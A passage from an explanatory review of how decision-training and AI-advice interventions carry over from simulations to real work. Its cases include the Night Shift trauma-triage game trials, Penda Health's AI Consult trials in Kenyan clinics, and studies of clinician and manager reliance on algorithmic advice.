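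The researchers attribute part of this to pattern recognition. Physicians readily transfer a patient shot in the torso but may keep a frail patient who has fallen, even though the guidelines can class both as severely injured. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Video Game Improves Emergency Doctor Trauma Triage Decision Making* (2026), Mohan gives the example of an older person with four broken ribs, who is as likely to die as a young person shot in the liver.

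Players of *Night Shift* play a young doctor at a small hospital. Some of his patients have injuries that physicians often underestimate. The player decides what to do with these patients, later sees what happens to them, and gets praise or reproach from other characters. The designers hoped that these experiences would change physicians' intuitions more than a textbook does.

In the first large test, in 2017, Mohan, Farris and colleagues randomly assigned 368 emergency physicians to spend an hour on either the game or conventional teaching apps (*Efficacy of educational video game versus traditional educational apps*). The physicians then treated ten simulated patients, four of them severely injured. Those who had played the game undertriaged 53% of the severe cases, compared with 64% among those who had used the apps, a difference of 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 16).

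Six months later, with new cases, the figures were 57% and 74%. The gap was wider, but the cases were different and only 122 physicians took part, so this doesn't show that the effect had grown. In the first simulation, the researchers also put some physicians under a heavier mental load, which had no clear effect on undertriage in either group. This is weak evidence against the concern that such training works only in calm conditions.

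A second simulation trial added a puzzle game and a group that received no training. According to Dartmouth's *‘Serious’ Video Games May Improve Physician Decision Making in Trauma Triage Situations*, both *Night Shift* and the puzzle game reduced undertriage, but a text-based exercise did not. *Night Shift* helped more with deceptive injuries than with obvious ones, which is the expected result if the game corrects pattern recognition.

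In *Does Preexisting Practice Modify How Video Games Recalibrate Physician Heuristics* (2019), Kulkarni, Barnato and colleagues compared these simulated results with what 275 of the physicians had done in practice before the trials, using claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Among physicians who had undertriaged more than 40% of their real patients, those trained with a game undertriaged 46% of the simulated ones, compared with 63% in the control group. Among the rest, the games made no difference (58% and 56%).

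This finding is fragile, so it is weak support for giving the training to the worst performers first. The researchers chose the 40% cutoff because it fitted the data best, and when they used each physician's exact rate of undertriage instead, the benefit no longer varied significantly with past practice. Half of the physicians had treated four or fewer severely injured Medicare patients in more than five years, so a single patient could move a physician across the cutoff.

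### From simulated patients to real ones

In an observational follow-up, the researchers also used claims records to track how the 688 physicians they had randomized in earlier trials of two digital interventions triaged real patients. Undertriage fell from 58% in the year before the trial to 41% in the year after it among physicians assigned to an intervention, and from 56% to 49% among controls.

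The fall was 10 points larger with the interventions, about what the simulations had suggested, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (P = 0.18). Only 228 of the 688 physicians had filed claims for severely injured patients at non-trauma centres. Still, the follow-up showed that researchers could measure real triage without placing an observer in the emergency department. It also showed why they needed a control group, since comparing only before and after would have led them to attribute the full 17-point fall to the interventions.

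For the next trial, reported in *Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines*, Mohan, Chang and colleagues (2026) recruited 800 physicians. They asked half of them to play an updated version of the game for two hours and then for 20 minutes each quarter. The others received only their usual education. Over the following year, the 800 physicians treated 41,073 injured Medicare patients, of whom 1,738 (4.2%) had severe injuries.

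Physicians in the game group undertriaged 402 of 819 severely injured patients (49%), compared with 527 of 919 (57%) in the control group. The adjusted difference was 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 13; P = 0.02). The training therefore changed real decisions, though the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to nearly twice the estimate.

The protocol specified a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit. The researchers reasoned that they would stop promoting the game whether it did harm or nothing. A one-sided test makes it easier to declare success, but this result would also pass the stricter two-sided test, because its 95% interval excludes zero. The University of Pittsburgh's *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2026) lists two versions from autumn 2025, after the follow-up year had ended. Those late changes are a concern only if someone had already compared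 the groups.

Patients in the game group did not clearly fare better. The share who died or returned to hospital within 30 days differed by 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval from 5 points lower to 4 points higher). A rough calculation shows why a much larger difference was unlikely. Suppose 30% of severely injured older patients die or are readmitted within 30 days, and a transfer cuts this risk by a quarter, to 22.5%. If physicians transfer 7 more patients in every 100, the overall rate falls by 7% of 7.5 points, or about half a point. The trial was far too small to detect a difference that small, so it neither confirms nor rules out a benefit to patients.

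The physicians also had unusually strong reasons to take part. They kept the tablet, worth about $350, that came with the game, and the protocol offered another $25 for each later session. Nearly all played at least once, but only 67% completed all four sessions. If a hospital merely recommended the game, its staff would probably play it less.

### How much of the effect survived

The best comparison of simulated and real effects comes from within the 800-physician trial. Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2025), in *An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers*, asked its participants to complete a new simulation in the first weeks. The results fit into the programme as follows:

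| Test | Undertriage without the game | Undertriage with the game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 trial, simulated patients | 64% | 53% | 11 points |
| Same trial, six months later | 74% | 57% | 17 points |
| 800-physician trial, simulated patients | 38% | 22% | 16 points |
| 800-physician trial, real patients over a year | 57% | 49% | 7 points (adjusted) |

In the large trial, the game reduced undertriage by 16 percentage points in simulation and by 7 in practice, a little under half as much. The gap was larger in relative terms, with undertriage falling by about two-fifths in simulation and about a seventh in practice.

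The ratio is uncertain. The published interval for the simulated effect, 15 to 18 points, is narrower than the intervals for the two groups allow. Combining the groups' intervals gives a range of roughly 11 to 21 points, which slightly overlaps the range for real patients. Also, 87% of the game group used the simulation, compared with 58% of the control group. If the physicians who skipped it differed from those who took part, the simulated figure could be too high or too low, although the researchers' checks for this did not change their conclusion.

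The effect may have shrunk partly because physicians forgot what the game taught them. They were supposed to complete the simulation within weeks of playing, while the Medicare figures cover a whole year. According to the University of Pittsburgh release, physicians followed the guidelines best within 30 days of playing, and the effect then faded until they played again. Mohan suggests that shorter, more frequent sessions, perhaps 90 seconds a week, might work better.

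But forgetting doesn't easily explain the 2017 trial, where the benefit was still visible in a simulation six months later. Physicians doing a trauma simulation for the researchers who supplied the game may remember its lessons because the test reminds them of it, a cue they don't get on an ordinary night shift.

### What the simulation left out

A physician can undertriage by failing to recognize that an injury is severe, or by recognizing it and keeping the patient anyway. Researchers can use signal detection theory to separate these causes by estimating how well a physician distinguishes severe from minor injuries and how much evidence the physician requires before transferring a patient.

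The game's designers had expected it to improve recognition, but in the simulation Mohan and colleagues found only a small improvement (0.2 standard deviations) and a larger increase in willingness to transfer (0.6). Overtriage, measured as the share of transferred patients who had only minor injuries, rose from 34% to 39%. This measure understates the change if the simulation contained equal numbers of severe and minor injuries, as its design suggests. In that case, physicians who had played the game transferred roughly half of the patients with minor injuries, compared with about a third in the control group.

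*Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real triage by 38 physicians in western Pennsylvania. The simulation was worst at capturing their willingness to transfer patients. In the simulation, participants transferred 84% of severely injured patients. In practice, the typical physician saw nine such patients a year and transferred two. For minor injuries, the figures were 37% in the simulation and about 15 of 579 patients in practice.

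The researchers suspect they made the simulation too easy to use. To speed up the cases, they offered 25 possible tests and treatments instead of the 250 in their earlier simulations, which removed much of the friction from transfer decisions. *Assessing the Validity of Using Serious Game Technology*, the group's 2014 study of an earlier simulation, found that physicians transferred only 31% of severe cases, in line with real practice. The physicians and cases were different, so the number of options may not fully explain the difference in transfer rates. But when transferring a patient takes almost no effort in a simulation, a change of mind will lead to more transfers there than in real practice.

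The simulation also overrepresented severe injuries, which made up half of its trauma cases but only about one in 65 of the injured patients these physicians saw in practice. A high rate of planted AI errors distorts a study in the same way. A physician who has just seen several severe injuries may be quicker to suspect another. Minor injuries in real life also include many that nobody would consider transferring.

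The simulation was also poor at identifying which physicians were reluctant to transfer patients. Their willingness to transfer simulated patients did not correlate significantly with their willingness in practice (0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.51). Recognition in the simulation correlated moderately with recognition in practice (0.46) among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, but not among the others. Recognition is hard to measure in practice when physicians see few severe cases. A shortage of cases can't explain the result for willingness, because the researchers calculated it from minor injuries, of which each physician saw hundreds.

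A simulation can correctly show that an intervention helps on average even if it ranks individuals badly. *Night Shift* reduced undertriage in both settings. But the weak correlations mean that a hospital shouldn't use the simulation to decide which physicians need training, and they make it harder to know why the game worked in practice.

Among real patients, overtriage (the share of transfers that were unnecessary) was 3 percentage points lower with the game (95% confidence interval from 6 points lower to 1 point higher). Mohan considers the lack of an increase a sign that the game may have improved diagnosis and did more than make physicians readier to transfer patients. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because greater readiness to transfer need not raise overtriage. Physicians in the game group transferred 51% of severely injured patients and the others 43%, about a fifth more.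 If they had also transferred a fifth more patients with minor injuries, overtriage would have stayed the same. To settle the question, we would need the share of all patients with minor injuries whom each group transferred.

### Training without a reminder

Researchers can keep a simulation from reminding people of their training by hiding the connection between the two. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) did this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave 290 graduate students a single training session against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody told them it was connected to the training.

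Some students happened to be scheduled for training before the case and others after it. Those trained first were less likely to choose the inferior option, which fitted their initial hypothesis. So a short course can influence a later decision even when people don't know they are being tested for bias. This answers the objection that trained people do well only because they can tell from the test what to look for.

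The case was still constructed. Its writers had decided which option was inferior, and the students lost nothing by choosing it. A manager who doubts a launch also has to persuade colleagues and explain the delay, just as a physician who recognizes a severe injury still has to arrange the transfer. The experiment tested whether people can recall and apply what they have learned, but not whether they act on it when doing so is difficult or risky. The timetable also determined who was trained first, rather than random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

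### Nudges in ordinary practice

Nudges appear when someone makes the decision, so people don't have to remember them. Persell and colleagues (2024) tested nudges for 18 months in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, a trial with 371 clinicians at 60 primary care practices. They randomly assigned whole practices to brief education alone or to education plus messages in the electronic health record. The messages appeared when a clinician was about to provide care that older patients seldom need, and drew attention to possible harm, professional norms and the clinician's reputation.

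Compared with education alone, the messages reduced prostate cancer blood tests in men aged 76 and over by about 9 a year for every 100 patients. Urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 and over fell by between 5 and 6. Overtreatment of diabetes, in which drugs lower an older patient's blood sugar more than necessary, fell by only 1.4. The researchers found no increase in emergency care for urinary infections or high blood sugar, but very high blood sugar became more common among the diabetes patients, by about half a case per 100.

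The three results may differ because a nudge works best when the better choice is also the easier one. A clinician can skip a blood test by doing nothing, but to stop overtreating diabetes, they have to change an established prescription and probably discuss it with the patient. The trial shows that messages on a screen can change what clinicians do over a year and a half, but it had no simulated stage, so it can't show how much of a laboratory effect carries over to real work. Unlike designers of AI tools, however, the researchers could tell from a patient's age and test results which orders were probably unnecessary.

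Published trials may overstate how well nudges work. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials by two large nudge units, teams that test nudges for US government agencies. Nudges increased the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, which covered about 23 million people.

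Both sets of trials measured real behaviour, so artificial cases cannot explain the gap. DellaVigna and Linos had access to all of the units' trials, including those that found no effect, whereas journals tend to publish the successes. They attribute about 70% of the gap, or about 5 of the 7.3 points, to this selective publication. Small samples increased its effect, because a small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large. Most of the rest of the gap came from differences in the kinds of nudges.

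An intervention may therefore have a smaller effect in a hospital than in a published vignette study because the first estimate was too high, rather than because the setting changed. This explanation fits *Night Shift* poorly. The drop from 16 points to 7 occurred within a single registered trial, and the researchers published both figures. They also found similar simulated effects across several trials, which would be unlikely if the first had been a fluke. Most AI interventions have been tested in only one small trial, so nobody can yet distinguish an inflated first estimate from an effect of the setting.

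### When answers to vignettes match behaviour

Vignettes can sometimes predict real behaviour closely. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) tested this in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. Some Swiss municipalities used to vote on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. The researchers asked Swiss citizens to decide on invented applicants with similar descriptions, then compared how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, mattered in the survey and in the votes.

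The survey results came close to the votes. The most accurate format showed two applicants side by side, and its estimates of how much each characteristic mattered were within about 2 percentage points of those from the real votes on average. Other formats were less accurate, so a vignette's layout affects how realistic the answers are, even with the same question and similar people.

However, the real decision in the Swiss study was unusually easy to imitate. Voters judged strangers from a written description and marked a ballot, so the survey left out little except the consequences. Emergency department triage differs from its simulation in many more ways. The Swiss study also tested whether vignettes can reveal what influences people's choices, but not whether an intervention would change those choices. It supports using vignettes where the job itself consists of reading a file and choosing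 an option, as in some lending and some reading of scans.

### What makes transfer more likely

The most important condition seems to be that acting on a better judgment is about as hard in the test as at work. The Swiss voters' task met this condition, but the emergency physicians' task did not. AI decision support varies in the same way. A radiologist who distrusts a flag on a mammogram can dismiss it with a click, both in a study and in a clinic. A ward doctor who distrusts a chatbot's diagnosis may have to order a scan, wait for it and justify the expense, whereas a participant in a vignette study only has to type a different answer. The effect of a warning will therefore probably shrink more from study to practice for the ward doctor than for the radiologist.

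An intervention is also more likely to change real decisions if people don't have to remember it. Persell's messages appeared with each order, while *Night Shift* needed repeated sessions to keep its effect. Sellier's students didn't need reminders, but they were tested on a single case, not over a year of work. Warnings, confidence displays and forcing functions are therefore more promising than one-off courses on automation bias, provided people don't learn to ignore them. Mohan's idea of very short weekly sessions could be a compromise for skills that an on-screen message can't teach.

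Debiasing can also help only if there are enough errors left to correct. In Mohan and colleagues' simulation, the game reduced undertriage by 18 percentage points among physicians who worked at least ten shifts a month, and by 6 among those who worked fewer. The busier physicians had more room to improve, since undertriage was 40% in their control group and 27% in the other physicians' control group. The difference in the game's effect was only borderline significant, but it agrees with the earlier finding about physicians with poor records. Debiasing is likely to do little in a hospital whose doctors already catch most of an AI's errors.

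Finally, the person who receives the intervention has to control the decision. Kulkarni and colleagues noticed that physicians with good records in practice did worse in the simulation, and suggested that their hospitals might explain some of their success. Mohan and colleagues raised the opposite possibility, that some hospitals encourage staff to keep severely injured patients. Training can't do much where the employer discourages the right choice, or where its procedures already ensure it.

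On these criteria, the traffic light that Qazi's group tested is a fairly good candidate for transfer. It appears with the advice, takes seconds to read and addresses a decision that the doctor controls. Expecting the full benefit of 7.6 percentage points in a hospital would still be unwise. If the benefit shrank as much as the effect of *Night Shift* did, about 3 points would remain, and the lower error rate of a working AI could reduce that further. One programme on a different problem is a weak basis for this estimate, but the estimate is a more cautious starting point for planning a trial than the vignette result.

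## What happens when people use AI advice in real work

Clinicians already use a traffic-light system much like the one Qazi's group tested. In January 2025, Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal at Penda means clinicians should doubt their own decision because the AI has flagged a possible serious mistake in it, whereas in the Qazi trial it meant doctors should doubt the AI's advice.

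The difference matters because people can misuse the two lights in opposite ways. Most experiments on automation bias test whether people follow wrong advice, but two large studies at Penda found that clinicians more often failed to act on good advice.

### A safety net for clinical officers

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. AI Consult runs inside the electronic medical record the officers use. Whenever an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that officers can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that they must acknowledge, but they can then continue without changing anything.

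In one case described in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

In an earlier version of AI Consult, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they clicked it in only about 60% of visits. Buçinca and colleagues had tested advice on demand as a forcing function, but in a busy clinic it means many patients get no check.

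*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the automatic version. Penda randomly gave it to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the AI checked the notes and recorded its alerts but hid them ("shadow mode"), so the researchers knew what these clinicians would have seen. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

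Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the AI, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They avoided about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures depend on the physicians' judgment, and physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

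### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

At first, the alerts changed little. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the AI's last check of at least one part of the notes was still red when the visit ended. In the first weeks, this share was 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those in shadow mode, who did not. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment.

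It had three parts. Experienced colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, coached others individually and discussed real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Managers monitored how each clinician responded and contacted those who seldom acted. They also praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well, and told each clinician their left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers it put them in. Many clinicians were surprised by their ranking.

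Coaches also changed how people worked. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after sending the patient to collect the medicine, so the alert came too late. Penda asked them to write the notes during the visit.

By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult left about 20% of visits in red, while the rate in the shadow group stayed at about 40%. The AI group also began to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. In that group, the share of visits in which the AI's first check of any part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%, with no similar drop in the shadow group.

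It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the coaching. Penda started active deployment at the same time for all clinicians who had AI Consult, and compared the results with the month before. During that first month, it also rewrote some of the AI's instructions and fixed a fault that had delayed alerts. Some early alerts were not reliably visible, so part of what looked like underreliance was a software problem.

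The evidence that the AI's effect on errors grew over time also looks weak. In the first month, clinicians with the AI made 4% fewer treatment errors and 6% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. Afterwards, they made 13% and 16% fewer. Korom and colleagues call the later effect significantly greater, but a rough calculation from their confidence intervals gives P values of about 0.07 for the change in treatment errors and 0.18 for the change in diagnostic errors. The reduction in errors in choosing tests was slightly smaller in the later period.

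The left-in-red rate also measures agreement with the AI, whether or not the AI is right. A clinician who correctly overrules a bad alert raises the rate as much as one who ignores a good alert. By the end of the study, the 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. Unless the AI never raised a bad alert in their visits, they must sometimes have followed wrong advice or added to their notes until the colour changed. Such additions may explain why ratings of the same notes by OpenAI's own models showed a larger reduction in treatment errors (about 20%) than the physicians' ratings did.

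Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had created a new risk. In three reports from the AI group, the AI had issued a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm. In one of these, a baby died after the AI had recommended oxygen in red alerts, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In another three reports, the AI had failed to suggest a safer choice, for example when a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. These may be omission errors, but the reports do not show whether the clinicians would have been more careful without the AI.

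### The randomized trial

Penda then took part in a larger test of whether patients benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. Nobody coached officers to follow the alerts or rewarded them for doing so as part of the trial.

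The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the AI. The data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure with the AI to 8% higher. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit in such a rare outcome.

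The notes improved more clearly. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave better ratings to the AI group's diagnoses (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plans (1.71). But an AI that checks notes can improve officers' notes more than the care they give. The researchers found no clear difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed and treated high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the AI cost about 4 cents. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* attributes the saving to officers choosing cheaper drugs, since they prescribed antibiotics about as often in both groups.

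The earlier study may have narrowed the difference between the groups. It ended four days before the trial began and covered 15 of the trial's 16 clinics. Penda has only a little over 100 clinical officers, so many of those in the control group had probably used AI Consult before. If they remembered what they had learned from its alerts, their patients benefited too.

Ordinary clinic work also disrupted the planned comparison. The researchers recorded 921 departures from the protocol. In 570 visits, the patient saw an officer who had not agreed to take part, and in 306 the patient saw more than one officer, often because of a shift change. In the other 45, a configuration error gave some control officers access to AI Consult until someone noticed. After exclusions and losses to follow-up, the main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Leaving out patients who saw more than one officer could distort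 the result if the AI affects how often officers transfer patients to each other, though nothing in the trial suggests that it did.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

Public accounts of the trial gave conflicting impressions because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. The University of Birmingham reported failure rates of 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it, while Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, a figure that comes from the adjusted odds ratio. Both accounts explained that the difference was not statistically significant.

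The two results can disagree when the groups treat different mixes of patients. Suppose that the AI helps at both of two invented clinics, but that most of the patients in the AI group attend the clinic where treatment fails more often:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
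| **Both clinics** | **70 of 4,000 (1.75%)** | **98 of 4,000 (2.45%)** |

The failure rate is lower with the AI at each clinic but higher with it when the clinics are combined. An adjusted analysis removes most of this distortion by comparing patients within each clinic.

Penda's clinics were unbalanced in the same way. Zimmerman, the largest, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman, the raw comparison was biased against the AI. Individual officers could have a similar effect, because one busy officer with many failures counts heavily in the raw rate but much less in a model that allows for differences between officers. Agweyu and colleagues do not say which of these explains the reversal.

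The adjusted result is the better estimate, because the trial assigned officers, not patients, to the two groups, and 103 officers are too few to guarantee similar patients in both. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the AI, but the statistical model pulls the estimates for small clinics towards the average for all clinics, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted result shows that the AI prevented treatment failures.

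### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's most useful evidence on reliance comes from 1,000 red alerts. An expert panel judged whether each one was safe and appropriate, whether the officer had followed it, and whether the officer's response was justified. The paper's flow diagram gives the number of alerts for each combination of rating and response:

| Experts' rating of the alert | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
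|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| **Total** | **195** | **573** | **232** | **1,000** |

Experts rated 918 of the alerts (about 92%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers did not follow 206 of these, or 22%. If partly following a sound alert also counts as underreliance, the figure is 738, or 80%. The true extent of underreliance depends on what officers left out, because an officer who changes a dangerous prescription but skips a minor question has followed the important part of the advice.

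The panel was strict, judging 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. In 502 of those, the officer had followed the alert at least partly. The panel judged 487 of the 573 partial responses unjustified, compared with 214 of the 232 refusals and 15 of the 195 cases of full adherence. The 71.6% rate therefore mainly reflects the panel's view that officers should have done more of what the alert suggested.

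Overreliance occurred too, but on far fewer alerts. Experts rated 42 alerts as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed 25 of these (60%), nine fully and 16 partly. They rejected bad alerts more often than sound ones (40% compared with 22%), which suggests they could partly tell them apart, but they fully followed about a fifth of each kind.

A general warning about AI errors would probably do harm here. The invented warning in the break-even example makes people reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong advice and 4 points more of the right advice. Here, it would lead officers to reject about 8 more of the 42 bad alerts and about 37 more of the 918 sound ones. Unless following a bad alert does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, Penda would do better to help officers act on sound advice.

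Officers may have had good reasons to ignore an alert that experts considered sound. Advice can be "safe and appropriate" without being useful. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest were seldom wrong. In the earlier study, clinicians complained about alerts that didn't account for which drugs were available locally. One clinician kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. An officer may also have known something about the patient that was missing from the notes the experts had to rely on.

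The sample also exaggerates how often officers reject the AI's advice overall. A red alert appears only when the AI flags a problem in what the officer wrote, so following it always means changing something, whereas officers follow a green light by doing nothing. A fair measure of reliance would have to include the green lights and the yellow alerts that officers never opened.

Most importantly, researchers who sample only red alerts cannot learn what happens when the AI misses a problem. Korom and colleagues found that physicians saw a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the AI's last check of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its last check of the treatment was green. So false all-clears may be much more common at Penda than bad red alerts. These figures include visits in shadow mode, where nobody saw the green tick. Researchers could test whether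 the tick makes clinicians careless by comparing the errors of clinicians who saw it with those of clinicians from whom it was hidden.

All these rates are for GPT-4o as of May 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. A better model would probably raise fewer bad alerts and miss fewer problems, but this trial can't show how clinicians would respond to it.

### When the light is green

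*If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) is a small Danish study that gives some evidence of how doctors respond when an AI labels an image green. The researchers interviewed seven ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital who check images for retinal damage caused by diabetes, and watched three of them work for about four hours each. Since 2018, the doctors had used an AI that labels each image green, yellow or red according to how many signs of damage it detects.

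When the AI labelled all of a patient's images green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of about 15. Even a doctor who was otherwise critical of the AI said he went through all-green cases quickly. This may often be sensible, because most of these patients are probably healthy. But the AI looks for only two signs of one disease, and one doctor recalled a large tumour on an image it had labelled green. Two of the seven doctors were unsure what some of the colours meant.

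The researchers then built a prototype with three safeguards against anchoring on the AI's label, and showed it to six ophthalmologists:

- **Hear the story first:** the doctor sees the images without labels and makes a diagnosis before the AI's result appears.
- **Decision justification:** a doctor who finds something abnormal has to write down the reason.
- **Consider the opposite:** if the doctor finds nothing but the AI does, the screen shows what the AI found.

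Three of the doctors could not imagine that the safeguards would make their diagnoses more accurate. The other three expected an improvement but thought it would take too much time. One said this would be the best way to work if she had "all the time in the world". The hospital promises patients same-day results, so doctors have to finish each screening within an hour of receiving the images. The doctors also found the written justification repetitive, because they already record their findings in the patient's file.

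Hiding the labels would slow doctors down. Each patient has ten images, and an all-green result saves a doctor roughly 100 seconds. If doctors had to examine every image at their normal pace before seeing the labels, they would need about an extra hour for every 36 such patients. The hospital bought the AI to save that time, but doctors who save time this way may miss something.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards don't always slow people down. Bach and colleagues cite an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato's group with 19 radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's result took no longer than those who saw it immediately, and agreed with the AI less often. But an experiment with willing volunteers may not capture the time that doctors save by skimming green images in a long screening session.

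"Consider the opposite" was the most popular safeguard, and four of the six doctors expected it to help most in catching missed details. It also takes the least time, because it interrupts doctors only when they disagree with the AI. But it cannot help when both the doctor and the AI have missed the problem. The interviews show which safeguards doctors might tolerate, but nobody measured whether any safeguard improved a diagnosis.

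### Price recommendations at Zara

Underreliance also occurs outside medicine. The fashion retailer Zara uses a pricing system that recommends how much to cut prices in clearance sales. In a controlled field experiment in 2008, Caro and Gallien (2011) found that the system raised clearance revenue by about 6%, so its advice was worth following on average. But managers often overruled it when Zara introduced it more widely. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that in the winter sales of 2010, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the system's recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46.4%.

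The managers already had a financial reason to follow good advice, because their pay rose with revenue. But they were used to judging a sale by how quickly the stock sold. The system often recommended leaving a price alone, even if some stock would remain unsold, because that would bring in more money overall, but managers cut the price anyway. They were more likely to overrule the system when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, as we would expect if they were judging by stock rather than revenue.

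When there were more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores overruled the system more often, while franchise managers tended to follow it slightly more. We therefore cannot predict from workload alone whether people will rely on an algorithm, because some busy people save effort by accepting its advice and others by returning to a familiar rule.

Zara changed the screen twice. The first change, displaying the revenue measure that the system was designed to maximize, had no significant effect. The second added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, franchise managers' adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points. According to UCLA Anderson Review, adherence rose only slightly among managers of Zara's own stores, who had already begun to consider the measure before it appeared on the screen.

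These managers seem to have needed a way to interpret the number more than the number itself. Penda gave its clinicians something similar by telling them how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues' rates. But Zara's measure was the company's actual goal, so a manager who rightly overruled a price recommendation could still bring in more revenue. Penda's rate measured agreement with the AI, so it got worse when a clinician overruled an alert, even if the clinician was right.

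Zara did not randomly assign managers to the new screens, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used a difference-in-differences analysis. This method compares how groups change over time and attributes any difference in those changes to the intervention, which is valid only if the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The study's data are from 2010 to 2013. The system optimized prices from sales forecasts, so its users received much narrower advice than a chatbot gives.

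### Being watched

Penda's managers could see who acted on the alerts, and they rewarded those who did. In other jobs, people may worry that relying on AI makes them look bad. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 American workers on Upwork, a freelancing website. They had to identify objects in 50 blurred images with help from an AI, which he told them was right 85% of the time. Workers chose an answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could switch to it. A human resources specialist would evaluate them, and the best had a higher chance of being rehired at double the pay.

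Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. In the first, the specialist would see only each worker's accuracy. In the second, the specialist would also see how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. In the third, the specialist would see both measures, but Almog told the workers he had assured the specialist that all candidates had a strong record.

Observed workers switched to the AI's answer on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for unobserved workers. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing when to switch. The result was about the same as if they had rejected some of the AI's answers at random.

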